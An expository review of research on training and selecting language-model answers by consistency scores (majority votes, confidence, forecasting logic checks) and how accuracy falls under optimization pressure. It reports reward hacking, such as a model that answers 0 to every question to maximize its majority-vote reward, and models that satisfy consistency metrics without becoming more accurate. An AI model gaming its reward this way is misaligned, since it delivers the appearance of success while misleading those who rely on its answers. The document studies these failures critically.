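# How accuracy changes as AI models are optimized for consistency

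## Consistency scores, accuracy and optimization pressure

A consistency score is a number that depends only on a model's own answers and rises when those answers agree with each other or obey a logical rule. Suppose a language model attempts the same math problem ten times, with the usual randomness in how it picks its words. It answers 12 seven times, 15 twice and 9 once. The vote share, the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer, is 0.7, and it can be calculated without an answer key.

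Accuracy here means the share of answers that match an independent answer key. The same vote share of 0.7 can occur with very different levels of accuracy. If the correct answer in the key is 12, seven of the ten samples are correct. If it is 15, two are correct, and if it is 20, none are. A question has a wrong majority when its most frequent answer is incorrect.

Taking more samples does not fix a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The winner among a few samples may differ from the answer the model would give most often over unlimited attempts, and that most frequent answer may itself be incorrect. Extra samples reduce the probability of the first error exponentially but do not reduce the second. If a question has only two possible answers and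 a model gives the wrong one 70% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote of 11 samples about 92% of the time and, by the paper's bound, a vote of 101 samples at least 99.97% of the time. A decisive majority can therefore look just as dependable when it is wrong as when it is right. Wang and colleagues also drew 32 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of 83 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. The model's answers were nearly unanimous on some problems and badly split on others.

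People nonetheless use consistency scores to choose answers and train models. Most of the evidence on how this affects accuracy comes from language models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters working on mathematics, science and code.

### Three families of score

The first family measures agreement among samples, and majority voting is its simplest member. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the vote into a training signal, the majority-vote reward. TTRL extracts the final answer from each sample, uses the most frequent one in place of the missing label, and gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it and 0 to the rest.

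Voting of this kind needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Two free-text samples may make the same point in different words, so some methods first group samples by meaning into semantic clusters, then score each sample by the share of all samples in its cluster. If seven of ten explanations attribute the tides to the Moon's gravity, each of those seven scores 0.7. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue both kinds of method and point out that many general tasks have no good rule for deciding when two answers match.

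Confidence measures form the second family. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. With two candidates at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), and at 99% and 1% it drops to about 0.06. Self-certainty measures the distance from an even spread, so it is higher when the model is more confident. It is 0 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second. Training methods average these values over all the tokens of an answer.

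Confidence measures such as self-certainty and entropy are not strictly consistency scores, since they can be computed from a single answer. But researchers train models on them for the same purpose, and the training fails in similar ways. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training separately on self-certainty, entropy and majority votes ended in collapse each time. The confidence rewards concentrated the model's probability on very few tokens, while the voting reward left the reasoning largely intact but spoiled the final answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn against treating any such measure as a probability of being correct unless someone has calibrated it against real outcomes.

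The third family tests logical relations between answers to different questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability of an event P and, separately, for the probability that P does not happen. That the two must sum to 1 is one of the ten rules they tested; another is that P cannot be more probable than something that follows from it. They measured each violation as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts of 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not-P give a violation of about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check.

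Forecast accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Forecasts can also be consistent without being accurate. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the negation rule but gets a Brier score of 0.25, no better than guessing. One that gives 0.9 to P and 0.1 to not-P also satisfies the rule, whether or not P comes true.

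### Why anyone optimizes a score without labels

Cost is the most common reason for training models on consistency instead of an answer key. An answer key has to cover every new question, and Zuo and colleagues argue that annotation on that scale becomes impractical as tasks grow in number and difficulty. Annotation is even harder in expert fields. Yang and colleagues observe that people struggle to check long chains of reasoning, and that near the limits of expert ability they may need a model's help to find the errors.

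Forecasting has a different problem because no amount of money can provide the labels before the questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. One can test a forecaster on past events instead, but the test is of little use if the model's training data may already include the outcomes.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expect that superhuman performance will require training on problems whose correct solutions humans may not know. If so, another signal has to replace human answers. That signal need not be consistency, and He and colleagues put more hope in external checkers, such as a compiler that runs a program's tests or software that verifies a formal proof, because these do not depend on the model's own distribution of answers. Consistency scores are most attractive where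 no such checker exists.

Consistency scores attract interest partly because training on them can improve accuracy at first. Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority votes, using unlabelled problems from the AIME 2024 competition, and its accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

### Proxy, gold score and pressure

The terms for what can go wrong come from work on reward models, which are neural networks that learn from examples of human choices to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the proxy, which is the measure being optimized, from the gold score, which is the measure one cares about. In its experiments, the proxies were reward models, and a larger reward model provided the gold score in place of human judgment. Here,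 the proxy is a consistency score and the gold score is accuracy.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares two rewards. The gold reward is 1 when a sample matches the reference answer, and the majority-vote reward is 1 when it matches the most frequent answer in its group. If the majority is right, the rewards are identical for every sample, so they can differ only on questions where the majority is wrong.

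In the opening example, if the correct answer is 15, the majority vote rewards the seven samples that answered 12 and withholds reward from the two that answered 15. Only the sample that answered 9 gets the reward an answer key would have given it. It is therefore useful to distinguish label accuracy, the share of questions whose majority answer is correct, from reward accuracy, the share of samples whose label-free reward equals the reward an answer key would give. Reward accuracy on this question is 1 in 10. If the correct answer were 20, it would be 3 in 10, even though no sample would be correct.

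Optimization pressure is how hard someone has pushed the answers or the model's weights towards a higher proxy score. There are two ways to do this.

Selecting among a model's answers does not change its weights. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization pressure. If the proxy is vote share, the method selects the most common answer. Once n is large enough to identify the answer the model gives most often, further sampling changes very little. If the proxy is a reward model's score, a larger n can keep changing the selection by turning up rarer answers with higher scores.

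In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to each question, a rule scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more probable. This repeats with the updated model, often for hundreds of steps.

In Wilson and colleagues' variant, how much training raises or lowers the probability of each answer depends on its reward minus the average reward of its group. If seven of ten samples answer 12, the average is 0.7, so each of those seven gets +0.3 and each of the others gets −0.7 (the optimizer may rescale both). These values do not depend on the answer key. If all ten samples agree, every difference is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

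KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the optimized model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. If training raises the share of samples that answer 12 from 70% to 99%, the divergence is about 0.31 nats, counting only whether the final answer is 12. Many training objectives subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to where it started.

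Researchers measure optimization pressure by the number of samples searched, the number of training steps, the KL divergence or the gain in the proxy score. These measures are hard to convert into one another. For example, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce a comparable effect.

An overoptimization curve plots the gold score against optimization pressure and shows it rising and then falling while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao et al. found this pattern for reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), however, allows for a plateau as well as a decline once the KL divergence passes a certain budget. When He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own majority votes, they saw the gold score rise and then fall.

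Researchers need to measure the optimization pressure at which accuracy stops rising, how fast it falls after that, and whether the curve matches that of a learned reward model. Formulas fitted to reward models could help predict where a consistency-trained model's accuracy will peak if the curves match, but could put the stopping point in the wrong place if the curves only look alike. Researchers also need to know what causes a decline, because noise in the score and exploitation of the score require different remedies.

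### A proxy that changes with the model

One reason to doubt that the curves will match is that a majority vote can change during training, whereas the reward model in Gao and colleagues' study stayed fixed. They studied what they call "static learned models", so a given response earns the same score at step 1 and at step 1,000. With a majority vote, the model being trained also supplies the standard it is scored against. He and colleagues define the vote with an index for the training step, because each step draws fresh samples from the current model and counts again. If the most common answer to a question shifts from 12 to 15, an answer of 12 that earned 1 at an earlier step now earns 0, though the problem hasn't changed.

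*From the Inside Out* (2026) attributes the problem with majority-vote rewards to using voting, a technique designed for models with fixed parameters, during training, when the parameters change. In its experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the vote share rose much faster under majority-vote rewards than under true labels, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. In a related setup, the reward comes from the model's own log-likelihoods. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes this setup as a coupled system in which the model and the reward change together.

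The coupling can help, because as the model improves, its votes can improve too, giving the next round of training better labels. Zuo and colleagues observed this on AMC problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the accuracy of single answers and of the majority answer rose together. The coupling can also reinforce errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer earns reward, becomes more popular, and wins the next vote by a larger margin. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply.

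The majority-vote reward is computed from the model's own answers, so a model can also maximize it by giving the same response to every question, as Shafayat and colleagues note. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model did roughly this after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it worked out the correct mass of 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel. The reward was 1.0 because all the sampled answers matched.

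Majority voting can give a fixed or a self-referential proxy, depending on when the vote happens. Collecting majority answers once from the starting model and training on them gives a fixed set of labels, errors included. Shafayat and colleagues describe earlier methods that stopped after one such round. Logical checks are somewhere in between. The rule that two probabilities sum to 1 never changes, but both probabilities come from the model, and training can satisfy the rule by changing either one.

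A fixed reward model can rescore old responses at any time, but when scores come from a vote, each response's score depends on the other samples from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one stage of training), so a record of the run has to include those samples too. Label accuracy measured before training describes only the starting model, so it has to be measured again at each later checkpoint.

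## Measuring how well consistency predicts accuracy before optimization

Anyone who plans to optimize a consistency score should first measure how well it predicts accuracy in the starting model. The usual summary is a correlation, which can be calculated across models, questions or samples. Each of these correlations supports a different use of the score.

### Models, questions and samples

A correlation across models treats each model as one data point and compares its average consistency with its overall accuracy. People rely on it when they choose between models without an answer key, for example between two forecasting systems whose questions resolve in 2028.

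A correlation across questions describes a single model. Each question is a data point with two values: the majority answer's vote share and whether that answer is right. People rely on this correlation when they accept answers above some vote share and send the rest to a human, or when they drop low-agreement questions from a training set.

A correlation across samples measures whether higher-scoring answers to a single question are more often correct. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning on group-relative rewards depend on this correlation because both compare an answer only with other answers to the same question.

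With a majority-vote reward, the correlation between reward and correctness across samples is 1 if the majority is right and some samples disagree with it. It is negative if the majority is wrong and some samples are correct. In the earlier example, with seven votes for 12, two for 15 and one for 9, the correlation is −0.76 if the correct answer is 15. It is undefined if no sample is correct or if all of them agree, because correctness then doesn't vary across samples.

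Consistency can predict accuracy well at one level, such as across models, but not at another, such as across a single model's answers. Suppose model A has a vote share of 0.9 on every question and gets 80% of them right, while model B has a vote share of 0.6 on every question and gets 50% right. The more consistent model is more accurate, but within each model, right and wrong answers have the same vote share, so vote share can't help decide which answers to trust.

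Consistency can also track accuracy across questions but not across samples for the same question. Suppose a model faces ten questions. On five of them, 90% of its samples give the correct answer. On the other five, 50% give the same wrong answer and 30% give the correct one. Accepting only majority answers with a vote share above 0.8 would let through only correct answers. But on each of the five harder questions, the correlation between giving the majority answer and being correct is about −0.65, and a majority-vote reward would train the model away from the correct answer, which it currently gives 30% of the time.

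### Ten consistency checks on forecasters

Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation across models. They used 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets that resolved between May and mid-August 2024, and 1,000 questions they had generated from news articles found through the search service NewsAPI. Every event fell after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

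A language model then combined these questions into logically related sets, such as P, Q and "both P and Q". Another step scored how relevant the questions in a set were to each other, to filter out sets of unrelated questions, such as one about SpaceX's valuation given a change in Sri Lanka's rice production. Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

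The forecasters used eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Most models ran both with and without a prompt asking for written reasoning. All eight date from 2024, and several are much larger than the models in most consistency-training experiments. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each of the ten checks, but o1-preview answered only 50 because of its cost.

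Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee, which they call the arbitrage metric. It treats the forecasts as opening prices in a prediction market with logarithmic payoffs. A trader who moves the price of an event from 0.5 to 0.6 gains ln(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, if the event happens and loses ln(0.5/0.4), about 0.22, if it does not. The trader picks whichever new prices guarantee the most. For the negation rule, with a forecast of p for the event and q for its negation, the profit comes to:

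violation = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the formula gives about 0.01, which is the failure threshold. The trader earns this by moving the prices to 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

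The metric penalizes the same gap more heavily when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but their violation is about 0.057.

A second measure, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. It measures inconsistency relative to the random error of a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts how often each event occurs. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass its threshold.

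The table lists the ten rules, where F is the forecast probability. The numbers are the correlations Paleka and colleagues found between violations of each rule and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive value means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Prediction sites, arbitrage | Prediction sites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
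|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and 0 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
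| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) and 1 | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P, Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
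| All checks together | | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Paleka and colleagues' combined consistency scores correlate positively with forecasting performance on both datasets, as their introduction says, but not every individual check does. On news questions, five of the 20 correlations for individual checks are negative, including two for Negation, perhaps the most obvious check to use. Cond does best overall, and its 0.92 is the only correlation above 0.9.

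Some checks may be uninformative because a forecaster can easily pass them without knowing anything. One that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten checks and fails But, Cond and CondCond (for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5). On the news questions, correlations are at least 0.54 for those three checks and for And, and at most 0.30 for the other six. However, this pattern comes from only one set of results, and on the prediction-site questions But's arbitrage correlation is only 0.20.

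Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than guessing, with a Brier score above 0.25, including Llama 3.1 8B without written reasoning. They did so because these forecasters would have inflated the correlation. A forecaster that is both very inaccurate and very inconsistent is an outlier that can produce a high correlation almost on its own. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that the correlations do not cover weak forecasters.

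There are also few data points. The paper names 15 forecasters, so at most 14 remain after the exclusion. With 14 independent points, the usual 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.86 for a correlation of 0.60, and about −0.75 to 0.21 for a correlation of −0.36. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several forecasters are the same model with a different prompt.

Some of the correlation also reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier score with error rates on the college questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was 0.55 on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, somewhat lower than the correlations for the combined consistency scores. Consistency may therefore help predict accuracy beyond what general ability predicts, but 14 forecasters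 are too few to estimate how much.

### Making one forecaster more consistent

A forecaster's negation errors correlate with its Brier score at 0.60 on the prediction-site questions, which suggests that correcting those errors might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent improves its accuracy, using ArbitrageForecaster, a procedure that adjusts an existing forecaster's probabilities. Given a question, it generates logically related questions, gets the base forecaster's probability for each, finds the consistent prices the trader would choose, and returns the new price for the original question.

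They used GPT-4o mini as the base forecaster and applied the procedure with Negation, Paraphrase or ExpEvidence, and in one set-up with Negation and Paraphrase together. They also applied it repeatedly, up to four times for some checks, with each round correcting the forecaster produced by the previous round. The number of rounds is a simple measure of optimization pressure.

ArbitrageForecaster does not guarantee consistency even on the check it uses. For example, a base forecaster might give 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines each forecast with the next and returns about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, which still disagree.

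In practice, optimizing for a check reduced violations of it, and more rounds reduced them further. The reduction was largest for Negation and smallest for ExpEvidence. Optimizing for Negation and Paraphrase together improved both. But the researchers saw no reliable improvement on the checks they had not optimized for, or in the Brier score. They describe the runs as preliminary, and the cost of repeated rounds limited them to testing a few set-ups on one base model.

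For example, given the earlier forecasts of 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its negation, the procedure lowers the forecast for the event to 0.45. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and if it does not, the error falls to 0.20. The change helps only if the forecast for the negation was the better informed of the two, and the rule doesn't indicate whether it was. Combining two forecasts can still reduce error if their mistakes are independent, but these come from the same model and may well share the same mistake.

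The result is compatible with the correlation across forecasters, which was measured on models that differ in training, size and knowledge, all of which can affect both consistency and accuracy. ArbitrageForecaster changes one model's consistency but not its knowledge. Paleka and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a consistency metric could learn to score well on it without forecasting better.

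### Accuracy at a given vote share

The most direct measurement for a single model is accuracy by vote-share band. One samples many answers to each question, finds the majority answer and its vote share, and groups the questions by vote share into bands, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1. One reports the number of questions in each band and the percentage of their majority answers that are correct.

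The number of samples matters because an observed vote share is an estimate of the long-run share. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer will reach 80% or more in about 38% of groups of ten samples, but in only about 3% of groups of 64. Small groups therefore mix questions from different bands, which makes the bands look more alike.

Two other statistics summarize the whole range in one number:

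- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen question with a right majority has a higher vote share than a randomly chosen question with a wrong majority, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if vote share is uninformative and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly.
- Rank correlation compares the order of questions by vote share with their order by accuracy, which is useful when accuracy on each question is a fraction. If that fraction is the share of samples that are correct, however, some of the correlation is automatic, because the fraction equals the vote share whenever the majority is right.

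Both statistics depend only on how the questions are ranked, so neither gives the probability that an answer with a vote share of 0.9 is correct.

That probability also depends on which questions are in the test set. In the two-answer setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, a question the model gets right 80% of the time and a question it gets right 20% of the time both have a long-run vote share of 0.8. Majority answers at that vote share are about 90% accurate if the test set has nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, but 50% accurate if it has equal numbers of each. A band table measured on one set of questions can therefore be badly wrong for a harder set, even with the same model.

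Wang and colleagues therefore use vote share as a sign of how likely the majority answer is to change if the model is sampled again, not of how likely it is to be right. Their training method makes more cautious updates on questions where the vote was close. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this adjustment gave 45.8% accuracy on the AMC problems, compared with 42.0% for the same method with a fixed setting. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the figures were 73.3% and 72.3%. So vote share can be useful on individual questions even when nobody knows how well it predicts correctness.

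An invented example shows why a correlation alone can mislead once optimization begins. A model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them the vote share is at least 0.8, and 63 of those majority answers are right. On the other 30, 12 are right. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables, is

(63 × 18 − 7 × 12) / √(70 × 30 × 75 × 25) ≈ 0.53

where 18 and 7 are the wrong answers in the low and high groups, and 75 and 25 are the total right and wrong.

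Someone then optimizes the model for agreement. All 100 questions now have a vote share above 0.8, and 72 majority answers are right. Phi is undefined because every question is in the same group, which makes the formula divide by zero. Overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 72%, but accuracy among high-agreement answers falls from 90% to 72%. Anyone who trusts every answer with a vote share above 0.8 now accepts 28 wrong answers instead of 7.

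The AUROC for these two groups falls from 0.78 to 0.5. This drop reflects the loss of information, but it doesn't show how likely an answer above the threshold is to be correct. Dividing the vote shares more finely might recover some information if they still ranged from 0.81 to 1, but not if they had all reached 1.

Accuracy at a given consistency score can fall even when the correlation between consistency and accuracy holds steady. Suppose a different model gets 35 of 50 questions right in the high-agreement group and 9 of 50 right in the low-agreement group. Its phi is about 0.52, almost the same as the first model's before optimization, but only 70% of its high-agreement answers are right. Reports that give this correlation should therefore also give the accuracy at each level of the score.

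Keeping the baseline for each question as well as the totals helps, because the totals show only the net change. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the share of problems whose label accuracy improves during training by the share whose label accuracy declines. In the invented example, the net loss of three right answers could mean that three majority answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a ratio of 0. It could also mean that 15 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, a ratio of 0.8, in which case the model changed far more than its accuracy suggests.

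### Wrong majorities on harder questions

The share of wrong majorities should also be broken down by difficulty, since an average over easy and hard questions may not describe either group well. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives majority-vote accuracy with 16 samples on three mathematics benchmarks. The base accuracies match those of its 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model before training on votes. The last column here is 100% minus the majority-vote accuracy.

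| Benchmark, from easiest to hardest | Single answers right | Majority answers right | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

On all three benchmarks, choosing the most common answer gives much higher accuracy than taking a single answer, and on AIME it more than doubles accuracy. So agreement among samples is informative even on the hardest set. But the most common answer is still wrong on four out of five AIME problems, which is easy to miss when looking only at the improvement from voting.

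Single-answer accuracy can be a poor predictor of where majority votes are wrong. On MATH-500, whose problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5, the same model's single answers were right 25.9% of the time at level 1 and 22.3% at level 5. After training on its own majority votes, it reached 95.0% at level 1 but only 47.0% at level 5. The most likely reason is that its majority votes were right much more often on the easy problems before training, though the paper does not report majority accuracy by level, which would be needed to confirm this.

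An outside check corrected few of these wrong majorities. In one comparison, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* had a small language model turn each solution into a program, run it, and give extra votes to solutions whose answer matched the program's output. The share of wrong majorities dropped from 80.8% to 79.2% on AIME, from 50.6% to 48.5% on AMC and from 35.0% to 34.5% on MATH-500. The checker itself makes mistakes, so a better one might correct more of the remaining errors.

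### Answers that survive rephrasing

If a model makes the same error every time it is asked a question, repeating the question cannot reveal the error, but rephrasing it might if the error depends on the wording. *Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) reports that correct answers stayed more consistent across rephrasings than wrong answers did in every model tested. The paper's explanation is that a correct solution depends on what the question means, so its probability should stay about the same when the wording changes.

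Their method has one model both solve the question and rewrite it, then scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies under the two wordings, which is low if either frequency is low. Suppose 80% of samples answer 12 and 20% answer 15 under the original wording, while under the new one 10% answer 12, 40% answer 15, and the other 50% are scattered among other answers. If the samples were pooled, 12 would win by 45% to 30%. The harmonic means are 0.18 for 12 and 0.27 for 15, so the method chooses 15.

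*Self-Harmony* reports the best results in 28 of 30 settings when a model trains on labels chosen this way. The proof that the harmonic mean beats majority voting depends on assumptions about how answers change when a question is rephrased. A misconception about the subject itself could persist however the question is worded, since a model that believes a false theorem will probably apply it to both versions.

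Across forecasters, paraphrase violations correlated with the Brier score at only 0.13 to 0.24 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues also cite earlier work by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The forecaster figures compare models, so they don't test whether consistency under rephrasing helps distinguish between competing answers from a single model. A model whose answers change a lot with the wording could still be more stable when it is right than when it is wrong.

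Wang and colleagues made a more relevant comparison by testing Co-Reward, a method that trains on agreement across alternative versions of a question. It finished with higher accuracy than plain majority voting in only two of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and in one of those the majority-vote run had collapsed. Training results like these depend on the rest of the method as well as the quality of its labels. A cleaner test would use the starting model to apply both ways of choosing a label to the same questions, then count how often each one picks the right answer.

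## Measuring optimization pressure and fitting a curve

Correlations measured on the starting model don't show how accuracy will change once a model is optimized for consistency, so researchers have to increase the optimization pressure in stages, measure accuracy at each stage and fit a curve to the results. Gao and colleagues did this for reward models in 2022, and later work still starts from their formulas.

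### The reward-model experiment

Gao and colleagues took their gold scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters because having people judge enough responses would have been too expensive. They produced 100,000 comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt, and recorded the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the comparisons for validation and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

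They optimized a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already learned from human examples to follow instructions. They optimized it against each proxy using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They shifted and scaled the gold score so that the starting model averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

They then plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root is closer to an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

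- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The logarithms are natural. The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Broadly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast the gain wears off. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimization against them could go further before the gold score fell.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably doesn't hold near d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0. Gao and colleagues tried several alternatives to it, but these fitted worse. They didn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

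### Where the fitted curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b)

and the gold score there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold score there is b·exp(a/b − 1).

The best-of-n curve returns to the starting score at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to it at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, so it declines more gradually.

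Gao and colleagues placed best-of-n experiments on this axis by calculating their KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, for n = 16 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The values of d are 1.35 and 2.43 respectively, so drawing 60 times as many samples less than doubles the distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples to reach.

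Small errors in the constants matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n because a/b is inside an exponential. If the true ratio is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. An estimate of 2.2 is 10% too high and gives a predicted peak of 11 nats, which is 49% too high. The same 10% error in the best-of-n formula makes the predicted KL divergence at the peak 21% too high.

### Why extra votes are not extra data

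Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their proxies but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the optimizer may spend, performance scales roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simple model in which each response has a gold score drawn from a normal distribution. The best of m draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. A KL budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K responses, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain, so the KL budget should grow in line with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

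The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n used up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from √log M at that size. The evidence that peak gold score rises very slowly with more data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

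The formula also levels off at high K instead of falling. It describes the best achievable gain, so modeling the decline after a peak still requires something like Gao and colleagues' curves.

Collecting more votes per question only measures more precisely what the model tends to answer. Each comparison counted in M also adds information from the gold model about which response is better. The number of votes is therefore not equivalent to M, even though both are amounts of data behind the proxy.

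The theory implies that a method with no comparisons can gain nothing, but voting more than doubled accuracy on AIME in the figures above. The theory assumes that the starting model's choice of response is unrelated to quality. This is false for mathematics problems, because language models often give the correct answer more frequently than any other. Voting relies on this relationship, so it can raise accuracy only as far as the share of questions whose most common answer is right.

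Recounting the votes during training doesn't change this. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh human labels, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score if the constants stayed the same across rounds. A recount updates the votes but adds no new human labels, so there's no reason to expect the same gain.

### Choosing an axis

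When answers are selected from multiple samples, the number of samples is the natural measure of optimization pressure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that when a reward model selected answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy (the gold score) first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

Steps are the easiest thing to count in training, but the amount of optimization in each step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of samples per question. When He and colleagues tuned five label-free rewards, batch size and the number of samples were among the settings that most affected how soon performance degraded.

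The number of training questions also affects optimization pressure. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on 128 questions or fewer was stable, whereas training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Its explanation is that every question reinforces a change that affects all answers in the same way, such as a preferred format or value. Two runs can therefore have the same number of steps per question, or even the same KL divergence per question, but different optimization pressure.

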